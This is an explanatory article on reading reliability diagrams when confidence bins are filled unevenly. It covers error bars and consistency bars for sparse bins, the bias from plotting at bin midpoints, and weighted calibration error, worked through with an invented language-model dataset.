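# Reliability diagrams with unevenly filled confidence bins: noisy points, bin midpoints and population-weighted calibration error

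## How a calibration plot is built

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. The horizontal axis shows the probability that a forecaster or model gave, and the vertical axis shows the share of those predictions that came true. Meteorologists have long used these graphs to check rain forecasts, and machine-learning researchers now use them to check image classifiers and language models. Although the graph is simple to make, it is easy to misread, mostly because its points don't show how many predictions each one represents.

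### What calibration means

If a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain and the next day is dry, the forecast was not wrong, since it allowed for a dry day. A fair check needs many days. About 80% of the days on which the forecaster announced an 80% chance should have been wet. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, stress that this can be judged only over a large and varied set of forecasts. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, the events he rates at 30% occur 30% of the time.

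The same idea carries over to a model that answers questions. Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model attaches to its answer being correct. Accuracy is the fraction of a group of answers that are correct. Calibration is the property that answers given with confidence $p$ are correct a fraction $p$ of the time, or in symbols

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

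So if a calibrated model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right.

Calibration matters to anyone who acts on predicted probabilities. Suppose that, for a spam filter, deleting a genuine message is four times as bad as letting a junk message through. The filter should then delete a message only when its probability of being spam exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. This rule works only if about 80% of the messages rated at 0.8 are spam. If the true figure is 60%, the filter deletes far too much genuine mail, and the rule itself contains no check for this error.

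A well-calibrated forecaster can still lack skill. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) point out in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* that this forecaster is useless to anyone who already knows the local climate.

### Where the confidence comes from

A yes/no forecast gives one probability, between 0 and 1, for one named event. A low probability expresses strong confidence that the event will not happen, so a 10% chance of rain is a fairly firm forecast of a dry day.

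A classifier that chooses among several categories gives each one a probability. Shown an iris flower, it might put 70% on the species setosa, 10% on versicolor and 20% on virginica. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses only the top answer, so the confidence is 0.7 and the outcome is whether "setosa" was right. With four categories, for example, the highest probability can never fall below 0.25, so the left-hand quarter of the plot stays empty. The plot also leaves out the 10% and the 20%, which may be poorly calibrated even when the top probabilities are well calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues complain that later authors do not always appreciate how much weaker top-answer calibration is than calibration of the whole set of probabilities.

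A language model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing "I am about 80% sure" after an answer. The model generates that percentage as text, like the rest of its reply, rather than assigning a probability to each category in a fixed list. The percentage need not be consistent with the model's other answers. A model could write 80% after each of two answers that cannot both be true, or 5% after the answer it chose to give. These percentages also tend to be round numbers, which has a small effect on the plot, described below.

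The same method works for all of them. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, observe that it is enough to record 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and to pair that number with the event's stated probability. For a rain forecast, the event is rain. For a classifier's top answer or a language model's stated percentage, the event is that the answer was correct.

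### Origins

The method comes from weather forecasting, where "reliability" is an old word for calibration. In 1920 Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts, grouped by stated probability, with the percentage of each group that rain followed. According to Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrate*, the reliability diagram is in effect a graph of that table. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and according to the review *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the field has uniquely large sets of forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on American programmes of this sort and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Kängsepp and colleagues cite that paper for the diagram,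 though Silva Filho and colleagues list similar plots as far back as Sanders in 1963. DeGroot and Fienberg developed a formal theory for comparing forecasters in the early 1980s. Machine learning researchers adopted the diagram later. In 2017 Guo and colleagues used it to compare LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a modern 110-layer ResNet on the same image-recognition task. LeNet's points ran close to the diagonal. ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

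### From predictions to points

The definition of calibration asks what happens at each exact value of $p$, and data seldom allow that. A neural network may give 0.8312 once and never again, and one answer at 0.8312 is either right or wrong. The way out is to group neighbouring values. (Forecasters who keep to a fixed scale can skip this step, because each value on the scale already forms a group.)

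Suppose a language model answers 1,000 open-ended questions, gives a confidence score for each answer, and gets 870 right.

The first step is to sort the answers into bins, which are groups of predictions with similar confidence that the plot treats as one point each. Here five bins, each 0.2 wide and labeled A to E, cover the range from 0 to 1. Researchers more often use 10, 15 or 20 bins, as Kängsepp and colleagues note, and they can also choose the boundaries in other ways, which can change the plot considerably. They also need to decide in advance where to put an answer that falls exactly on a boundary. Guo and colleagues put a confidence of exactly 0.8 in the lower bin, while Kängsepp and colleagues put it in the upper one. This choice hardly matters for a classifier's many-decimal probabilities, but it can move a large block of answers from one point to another if a language model often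 writes "80%".

The second step is to work out three numbers for each bin: the count of answers, their average confidence and their accuracy. For bin $k$, with $n_k$ answers, confidences $p_i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{conf}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} p_i, \qquad \text{acc}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} y_i.$$

Bin D, for example, holds 160 answers whose confidences add up to 118.4, so their average confidence is 0.74. The model got 112 of them right, so their accuracy is 0.70. The calibration gap is the accuracy minus the average confidence, here 0.70 − 0.74 = −0.04. A negative gap means the model is overconfident in that bin.

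| Bin | Range of confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.2 | 5 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| C | 0.4 to 0.6 | 25 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.6 to 0.8 | 160 | 0.74 | 112 | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| E | 0.8 to 1 | 800 | 0.96 | 736 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| All | 0 to 1 | 1,000 | 0.902 | 870 | 0.870 | −0.032 |

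The third step is to draw one point per bin, with average confidence as the horizontal position and accuracy as the height. Bin D's point goes at (0.74, 0.70). An empty bin gets no point. Some authors instead draw a bar over each bin's range, with accuracy as its height and the gap shown in a second colour.

The fourth step is to add the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which marks perfect calibration. If every answer with confidence $p$ has a chance $p$ of being right, then the expected number of correct answers in a bin is the sum of the confidences in it. Dividing both by the number of answers in the bin gives an expected accuracy equal to the average confidence. In bin D, a perfectly calibrated model would get 118.4 of the 160 answers right on average, while this one got 112.

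The last step is to add a histogram of the number of answers in each bin. It usually goes above or below the diagram on the same horizontal axis, or as a small inset in one corner.

### Reading points above and below the diagonal

If a point lies above the diagonal, the model answered questions in that bin correctly more often than its confidence implied, so it was underconfident there. A point below the diagonal shows overconfidence. The calibration gap is the vertical distance from the point to the diagonal.

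The distance can also be used to correct a forecast. *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, gives an illustrative set of seasonal forecasts in which an event forecast at 65% probability occurred about 55% of the time. Someone who knows this can read "65%" as "55%". Dawid mentions the same common suggestion, that if it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster announced 30%, the listener might best assume 20%.

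With yes/no forecasts, overconfidence can put points above the diagonal as well as below it. If it rains on 30% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance, the point lies above the diagonal, yet the forecaster was too sure of dry weather. An overconfident forecaster's points are therefore too high on the left and too low on the right, which makes the line flatter than the diagonal, as in the Met Office's illustration. An underconfident forecaster produces the reverse, a line that is too steep in the middle. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reading such plots horizontally, because a forecaster controls the probabilities on the horizontal axis but not the weather on the vertical one. Read this way, an underconfident forecaster's points are too close to the middle of the horizontal axis and need to move outwards.

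### Why the histogram belongs with the plot

Guo and colleagues note that a reliability diagram does not show the share of predictions in each bin, so readers cannot use it alone to estimate how many predictions are calibrated.

If the counts in the invented data set were reversed, so that bin A held 800 answers and bin E held 5, and each bin's average confidence and accuracy stayed as close to the table as whole numbers allow, the diagram would look practically the same. But the model would be far underconfident on about four fifths of its answers, whereas the original model is slightly overconfident on nearly all of them. Xenopoulos and colleagues note that models with vastly different calibration errors can have diagrams that look identical. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, likewise attribute most of the difficulty in reading these graphs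 to the uneven spread of forecast probabilities and the choice of bins.

There is a theoretical reason as well. DeGroot and Fienberg describe a forecaster's performance with two functions. One gives how often the forecaster uses each probability $x$, and the other gives how often the event occurs when the forecaster uses it. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, writes the same split as a product:

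$$p(f, o) = q(o \mid f)\, r(f).$$

Here $f$ is the forecast and $o$ the observed outcome. The left-hand side is the full record of which forecasts went with which outcomes. The points of a reliability diagram show $q$, the outcomes given each forecast, and the histogram shows $r$, the frequency of each forecast. Both are needed to recover the full record. For example, two perfectly calibrated forecasters in the same town might both use the probabilities 10%, 30% and 90%, but one forecasts 30% almost every day and the other rarely does. The second is far more useful, yet both diagrams have the same three points on the diagonal, and only the histograms differ.

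Meteorologists show the counts in several ways. The Met Office adds a "sharpness diagram", a second chart showing how often each probability was forecast. A rain-forecast plot from the NSSL, a US government storm laboratory, lists the counts under each of the twelve probabilities that the forecasters used. Other authors scale each marker with the number of forecasts behind it. For seasonal outlooks in which the long-run average of one third was by far the most common forecast, Wilks drew the inset bars on a logarithmic scale, thickened the lines between points with larger samples, and left out any point with fewer than 10 forecasts.

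The invented example needs similar measures. On a linear scale, if bin E's bar were 80 millimetres tall, bin A's would be half a millimetre, and a reader could easily think the bin was empty. Under Wilks's rule, bin A would lose its point, and bin B would just keep its own because it has exactly 10 answers.

With all five points drawn, bins A, B and C lie well above the diagonal, at heights of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and bins D and E lie just under it. The histogram shows that A, B and C together hold only 40 answers, 4% of the total, and points from such small bins are noisy. The model was overconfident in the bins that hold the other 960 answers, and over the whole set its average confidence of 0.902 exceeds its accuracy of 0.870. Someone who saw only the points would probably conclude that the model is strongly underconfident at low and middling confidence and about right at the top.

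## Why sparsely filled bins give noisy points

Reliability diagrams for classifiers and language models often have bins filled as unevenly as those in the invented data set. This matters because the accuracy of a handful of answers depends heavily on luck.

### Why low-confidence bins are often nearly empty

The top answer of a four-category classifier has a probability of at least 0.25, because the probabilities of $K$ options average $1/K$ and the largest cannot be below the average. The floor is 0.5 for two options and 0.1 for ten. (*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum as 0.5 for multiclass classifiers in general, but that is true only with two classes.) Few answers come close to the floor, because all the options would need nearly equal probabilities. With four options and a top probability of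 0.26, for example, the other three must sum to 0.74 without any exceeding 0.26, so all four lie between 0.22 and 0.26.

Open-ended questions have no such floor, and a language model may well write that it is 5% sure. But a capable, calibrated model can only rarely report low confidence. If it gets 87% of its answers right, its average confidence must be 0.87. At most 162 answers in 1,000 could then have a confidence of 0.2 or less, even if the model were completely certain of all the others.

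Real models tend to leave the low bins emptier than that, because they remain confident when they are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. All three put most of their stated confidence on a few high values, and fewer than 5% of responses fell below 0.5. At that rate, sorting 1,000 answers into ten bins of equal width would leave fewer than 50 in the lower five bins combined. Stated confidence was also concentrated on high values among the wrong answers. Training one of the models with a reward for good calibration did not remove this pattern. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the share of correct answers dropped by 39.1%, but average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

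Stated percentages also tend to be round numbers, which adds to the crowding. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that language models' stated confidence lies mostly between 80% and 100% and is mostly a multiple of 5. A few bins then receive many answers while neighbouring bins receive almost none.

Narrower bins make the shortage worse. Sumler and colleagues repeat a warning from Nixon and colleagues that using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each and increases the variance. With 20 bins instead of five, bin A's five answers would be spread over up to four points.

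### The standard error of a bin's accuracy

Suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated and gives $n$ answers, each with confidence $p$. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the average score is $p$ in the long run. A right answer has probability $p$ and lies $1-p$ above that average. A wrong answer has probability $1-p$ and lies $p$ below it. The variance of one score is therefore

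$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent answers add up, so the number of right answers has variance $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is that number divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. Taking the square root gives the standard error, which measures how far the accuracy typically falls from $p$ by chance alone:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Because $n$ is under a square root, a bin needs four times as many answers to halve its standard error. The numerator is largest at $p = 0.5$, so with equal counts, a point in the middle of the plot is noisier than one near either end. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) plots a ten-bin example from 500 simulated predictions, and the error bars are longest around the middle.

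The table shows the formula applied to the invented data, with each bin's average confidence as $p$. The last column gives the chance that a perfectly calibrated model would produce an accuracy at least as far from the bin's average confidence as the observed accuracy, in the same direction.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Chance if calibrated |
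|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.134 | +2.2 | 8% |
| B | 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.145 | +1.4 | 15% |
| C | 25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.100 | +1.0 | 21% |
| D | 160 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.035 | −1.2 | 14% |
| E | 800 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.007 | −5.8 | about 1 in 5 million |

Bin A has by far the largest gap on the plot, but a perfectly calibrated model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. At a confidence of 0.10, the chance of no right answers in five is $0.9^5$, or 59%, and the chance of exactly one is $5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^4$, or 33%, which leaves 8% for two or more. No model could have put this point on the diagonal, because five answers allow only accuracies of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. One more right answer moves the point up by 0.2 in bin A, compared with about 0.001 in bin E.

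Bin E's gap is barely visible on the plot, but it is nearly six standard errors. A calibrated model would have made about 32 mistakes there, and this one made 64. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, so the model is overconfident in its most confident predictions.

A result as high as bin A's has an exact chance of 8%. The normal curve gives about 1%, which is too low because with five answers at 10% the possible results are few and lopsided. Many people would call bin A's gap of 2.2 standard errors significant too, because the usual rule that anything beyond two is suspicious relies on the normal curve.

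None of the three sparse bins gives much evidence of miscalibration by itself. Together, their 40 answers had confidences adding up to 16, and 22 were right. A calibrated model would get 22 or more right about 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of underconfidence at low confidence, and it is weaker still if someone pooled the bins only after seeing that all three points were high.

These figures are calculated as if every answer in a bin had the same confidence. If the confidences vary within the bin, the true standard error is slightly smaller. In bin C the difference is at most 0.002, however much the confidences vary.

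Dependence between answers is a bigger worry. If an evaluator asks a model each question three times and counts all three responses, but the three are always right or wrong together, the bin has only a third as many independent answers as its count implies. The real standard error is then about 1.7 times the one from the formula.

### Confidence intervals around each accuracy

One remedy is to draw a vertical bar through each point, covering the range of true accuracies that fit the results. The textbook 95% interval uses the normal curve and extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed accuracy, which also replaces $p$ in the standard error formula. For bin E this gives 0.90 to 0.94, which is reasonable. For bin A it gives −0.03 to 0.83, but accuracy cannot be negative. If all five answers in bin A had been wrong, the estimated standard error would be zero and the interval would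 have no width, even though five wrong answers cannot prove that the model is never right.

Wilson's score interval avoids both faults. It keeps every value of $p$ for which the observed accuracy is within $z$ standard errors, and it computes the standard error from that $p$ rather than from the observed accuracy. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\text{acc} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc}) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

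$z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark for language models, uses the same formula with $z = 1.645$ to draw 90% intervals around model accuracies. The software package calzone draws 95% Wilson intervals on its calibration plots, but according to its documentation page *Reliability diagram*, these intervals are for reference only and may not be exact.

The caution is justified for tiny bins. Wilson's interval for bin A is 0.12 to 0.77, which just excludes 0.10, because it still uses a normal approximation. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its lower end is the value of $p$ at which the chance of two or more right answers out of five is 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which the chance of two or fewer is 2.5%. For bin A that gives 0.05 to 0.85, which includes 0.10.

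For five answers with a true success rate of 0.1, the normal interval contains the true rate only 40% of the time, mostly because it has zero width whenever all five answers are wrong. The Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval 99%, which is more than the nominal 95% but comes with longer bars. The three intervals hardly differ for a bin with 160 answers, such as bin D, so the choice matters only for sparsely filled bins.

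### Consistency bars around the diagonal

Bröcker and Smith approached the problem from the other side. Instead of estimating the true accuracy in each bin, they asked how likely the observed frequencies would be if the forecasts were reliable. Their consistency bars mark the range in which each point should fall if the model is perfectly calibrated. The method is a simulation, and for the invented data it works like this:

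1. Draw 1,000 confidences at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will turn up several times and others not at all.
2. Give each drawn confidence $p$ a new outcome, correct with probability $p$ and wrong otherwise. The model's real results play no part.
3. Sort these simulated answers into the same five bins and work out the accuracy in each.
4. Repeat the whole process several hundred times.
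5. In each bin, discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the simulated accuracies. The bar runs over what remains.

The R package SpecsVerification does all this. Its manual page, *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts*, lists defaults of 500 rounds, ten bins and 95% bars. The function also returns the number of forecasts in each bin.

The second step separates this method from the ordinary bootstrap, a common way of measuring uncertainty. The bootstrap repeatedly draws forecasts together with their real outcomes and recalculates the statistic each time, as described in *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, a guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) uses it on calibration plots by plotting 20 resampled curves in light grey behind the main one. Their spread shows how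 much the curve might have moved with other data. The bootstrap does badly in the sparsest bins, because if all five answers in a bin are wrong, every resample from that bin also has an accuracy of zero.

For yes/no outcomes, the simulation can also be skipped. Verkade (2023), in *Confidence intervals for the reliability diagram*, proposes using the Poisson binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of successes when every forecast has its own probability. Verkade calls the results confidence intervals, but they are effectively consistency bars because they show how far a perfectly reliable system's points could be expected to fall from the diagonal.

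The next table compares the two kinds of bar. For simplicity, its consistency bars use the plain binomial distribution and keep each bin's count fixed.

| Bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval | 95% consistency bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.77 | 0 to 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0 to 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.41 to 0.77 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
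| D | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| E | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.95 to 0.97 |

Only bin E's point lies outside its consistency bar. Bin A's point is exactly at the top of its bar. Full resampling would extend bin A's bar to about 0.5, because the number of answers in the bin changes from round to round, and its accuracy can easily reach 0.5 when it receives two or four answers.

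*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) distinguishes consistency bars from confidence intervals. Consistency bars assume calibration and sit around the diagonal, so they work much like a statistical test. Confidence intervals sit around the estimate and show where the true accuracy probably is. Consistency bars are therefore more useful for deciding whether a model is calibrated, and confidence intervals for correcting the confidence of a model already judged to be miscalibrated. In bin E, the consistency bar shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and the Wilson interval puts the overconfidence between about 0.02 and 0.06.

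A point inside its consistency bar does not prove that the model is calibrated, because a long bar can include points from a badly calibrated model. If the model's true accuracy at a confidence of 0.10 were 0.40, its point for five answers would still fall within bin A's bar 68% of the time.

The more bins a plot has, the more likely at least one point is to fall outside its error bar by chance. With ten independent bins and error bars with exactly 95% coverage, a perfectly calibrated model would have at least one point outside its bar about 40% of the time. One such point among ten is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration unless it is far outside its bar, as bin E's is.

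Both kinds of bar usually assume independent cases. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, criticised Bröcker and Smith's method for this. They worked on wind power, where one hour's wind is much like the next, and found that dependence between successive cases pushes even a reliable forecaster's points further from the diagonal than independent sampling would. They conceded that independence might be acceptable for yes/no events, since the cases in any one probability class may be scattered over the whole period. CAWCR's guide recommends resampling whole blocks of related cases when dependence is strong. For a language model, the natural block would be all the responses to one question, or all the questions about one passage.

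### Leaving out small bins

Many authors omit the points they distrust. Wilks's cut-off of 10 forecasts for seasonal outlooks is still in use. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) omits bins with fewer than 10 samples from its plots of language models trained to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Omitting such bins makes a figure that compares several models easier to read, because a few stray points can make one curve zigzag across the others. Dimitriadis and colleagues show a sharp upward spike in a plot of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and attribute it to sparsely filled bins.

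But a cut-off of 10 samples is a crude guide to noise. In the invented data, it removes bin A, which has a standard error of 0.134, and keeps bin B, which has a higher one of 0.145. Ten samples may also come from fewer than ten questions. Finlay and colleagues drew three responses to most questions and twelve to each question in one science test, so if each response counts as a sample, a single science question could put a bin over the cut-off.

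Omitting a sparsely filled bin also hides whether the model never used that range of confidence or used it nine times. The difference matters to anyone who plans to send low-confidence answers to a human for checking, because a model that almost never reports low confidence will almost never trigger the check. When several models share a plot, the cut-off may also remove different bins for different models, so that their curves cover different ranges. In the extreme case, a model gives almost every answer the same confidence, and the rule leaves one point near the diagonal. One of the models that Finlay and colleagues tested came close to this. Its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

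Raising the minimum number of answers per bin removes more noise but also more evidence. With a minimum of 30, the plot would omit bins A, B and C and show only two points, both just below the diagonal. Those points would correctly describe 96% of the answers, but the plot would no longer show the weak sign of underconfidence in the other 40, or even that those answers existed.

Keeping the small bins does little harm if the plot marks them as small. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) plots the bin counts below the diagram on a logarithmic axis, as Wilks did in his inset, and Xenopoulos and colleagues suggest scaled markers or confidence intervals. Authors who prefer to drop bins can at least state the cut-off and the number of predictions it removed in the caption.

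## Bin midpoint against average confidence

The points for bins A, B and C are noisy because those bins hold so few answers. Noise matters much less for bins D and E, which hold 960 answers, but a reader can still misjudge them by using the middle of a bin's range as the confidence of its answers, rather than their average confidence. This mistake moves a point sideways. Giving every point equal importance, however many answers it represents, is a different mistake. People often make both, and correcting one does not correct the other.

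### What the midpoint adds to the calibration gap

The bin-midpoint error is a bin's accuracy minus the midpoint of its range. If $m_k$ is the midpoint of bin $k$, adding and subtracting the average confidence gives

$$\text{acc}_k - m_k = (\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k) + (\text{conf}_k - m_k).$$

The first term on the right is the calibration gap. The second term, the shift, depends only on where in the bin the predictions lie. It would be the same whether every answer in the bin were right or wrong, so it contains no information about calibration.

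A bin's average confidence can be at most half a bin's width from its midpoint, because the average of numbers between two boundaries also lies between them. That limit is 0.1 for the five bins of the invented data set and 0.05 for the more common ten.

| Bin | Midpoint | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Shift | Bin-midpoint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
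| B | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.92 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.02 |

In bin D the shift cancels the gap, so a model that is overconfident by 0.04 looks perfectly calibrated. In bin E the shift is larger than the gap, and the model looks underconfident by 0.02 when it is overconfident by 0.04. With midpoints, all five points lie on or above the diagonal. A reader would conclude that the model is never overconfident, although it is overconfident in the two bins that hold 96% of its answers.

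Accuracy should be compared with average confidence because the sum of a bin's confidences is the number of correct answers expected from a calibrated model. For bin E, that sum is 768. Using the midpoint instead of the average gives 720, which doesn't match the model's confidences.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that a model's binned calibration error, in its squared form, equals the calibration error of a simplified model that replaces every prediction with the average prediction in its bin. Measuring from midpoints also tests a simplified model, but one that replaces every prediction with its bin's midpoint, such as 0.9 for every answer in bin E. That model would be slightly underconfident, because its average confidence over all 1,000 answers would be 0.848, below the accuracy of 0.870. The real model's average confidence is 0.902, above the accuracy.

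### Errors from a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.97 and gets 97% of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated. With ten bins, all its answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, which has a midpoint of 0.95. The bin-midpoint error is 0.97 − 0.95 = +0.02, and the model looks underconfident only because 0.97 is not the middle of the bin.

Silva Filho and colleagues construct two extreme examples with a binary classifier and two bins that meet at 0.5. In the first, the classifier gives four cases a probability of 0, and one of them is positive. It gives another four a probability of 1, and three of them are positive. The classifier is wrong by 0.25 at both ends, but plotting at the bin midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75, puts both points on the diagonal. In the second, the classifier gives one negative case a probability of 0 and one positive case a probability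 of 1. These predictions are perfect, but both points are 0.25 from the diagonal, half a bin's width. Silva Filho and colleagues credit Bröcker and Smith with observing that perfectly calibrated scores can produce points this far from the diagonal.

Collecting more answers shrinks a bin's standard error but doesn't change the shift caused by using the midpoint, so the shift misleads most in the fullest bins, which readers have most reason to trust. Bin E's accuracy is 5.8 standard errors below its average confidence but only 1.9 above its midpoint. Someone who tested it against the midpoint would find the difference inside the usual limit of two and might pass the model as calibrated. Consistency bars offer some protection if the software simulates outcomes from the model's real confidences. Bin E's bar would then still run from 0.95 to 0.97, visibly off the diagonal at a horizontal position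 of 0.9.

### Weighting does not repair the midpoint error

Since so few answers lie behind the leftmost points, an obvious remedy is to weight each bin by its share of the answers. With calibration gaps, the weighted average of the absolute values (the expected calibration error) is

$$\frac{5(0.30) + 10(0.20) + 25(0.10) + 160(0.04) + 800(0.04)}{1000} = 0.044.$$

The same calculation with bin-midpoint errors is

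$$\frac{5(0.30) + 10(0.20) + 25(0.10) + 160(0.00) + 800(0.02)}{1000} = 0.022.$$

Both figures use the correct weights, but the second is only half the first. A plain average of the five bin-midpoint errors, which ignores the weights as well as using midpoints, is 0.124. Weighting keeps bin A from having too much influence, but it gives nearly all the influence to bins D and E, the only two with a shift.

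The midpoint version can also rank models in the wrong order. On the same five bins, the calibrated model whose confidence is always 0.97 has all its answers in the bin with midpoint 0.9, so its weighted score is 0.07. That is more than three times the overconfident model's score of 0.022. With average confidence instead of midpoints, the calibrated model scores 0 and the overconfident model scores 0.044.

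### When midpoints do no harm

A bin's midpoint gives the right answer when it equals the bin's average confidence, which is why the two kinds of error agree in bins A, B and C. The two values are equal when predictions spread evenly across a bin, or when a forecaster uses only values that lie at the midpoints. For example, if a meteorologist announces only multiples of 10%, bins that run from 5% to 15%, 15% to 25% and so on put every forecast from 10% to 90% at the centre of its bin.

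A moderately uneven spread of predictions within a bin moves the average confidence only slightly away from the midpoint. If the density of predictions rises linearly across the bin and is three times as high at the top as at the bottom, the average is one twelfth of the bin's width above the midpoint, or about 0.008 for a bin 0.1 wide. Narrower bins reduce the shift further but leave fewer predictions in each.

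Predictions are rarely spread so evenly within a bin near 1, where capable models make most of their predictions. If a calibrated model is right 96% of the time in its top bin, its average confidence there is 0.96, wherever the bin's lower boundary lies. With five equal-width bins, the top bin's midpoint is 0.9, so plotting at the midpoint puts a calibrated model's point on the diagonal only if the model gets 90% of those answers right. Rain forecasts in a dry season can shift the point in the opposite direction. If a bin from 0 to 10% contains only days with a forecast of exactly 0%, and all of them are dry, plotting at the midpoint puts the point 5 percentage points below the diagonal.

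Bin midpoints work less well for the round percentages that language models state. In the tests in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most of these percentages fell on only two or three values, such as 95 and 100. If a model splits its answers equally between those two, its average confidence is 0.975. The midpoint of the top bin is 0.95 with ten equal-width bins and 0.9 with five, so plotting at the midpoint shifts the point by 0.025 or 0.075.

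Narrower bins do not remove this problem, because round numbers tend to fall on the boundaries. With 20 bins, each 0.05 wide, every multiple of 5% is a boundary. If a calibrated model's confidence is always 85% and boundary values go into the lower bin (0.80 to 0.85), as in Guo and colleagues' convention, the model looks underconfident by 0.025 when measured from the bin midpoint. If boundary values go into the upper bin (0.85 to 0.90), it looks overconfident by 0.025. Both errors are the largest that a bin of this width allows. Measured from average confidence, the gap is zero under either convention.

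### What varies inside a bin

Plotting a bin's point at its average confidence instead of its midpoint puts the point in the right place, but it still represents many different predictions. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) derives the two terms missing from the usual decomposition when predictions are binned.

They started from the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and its outcome. Forecasters usually split this score into three parts: reliability (REL), which measures the calibration gaps; resolution (RES), which measures how much the accuracy differs between bins; and uncertainty (UNC), which depends only on how common the event is. The split is exact if each group contains a single forecast value, and early studies such as Murphy's in 1971 grouped forecasts in that way. With bins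 that mix several values, Stephenson and colleagues showed that the score has five parts:

$$\text{BS} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC} + \text{WBV} - \text{WBC}.$$

The fourth part is the within-bin variance, the average squared distance of each forecast from its bin's average:

$$\text{WBV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (p_i - \text{conf}_k)^2.$$

The fifth is the within-bin covariance, which is large when the higher forecasts within a bin go with the events that happened:

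$$\text{WBC} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (y_i - \text{acc}_k)(p_i - \text{conf}_k).$$

Both vanish if every forecast in a bin has the same value.

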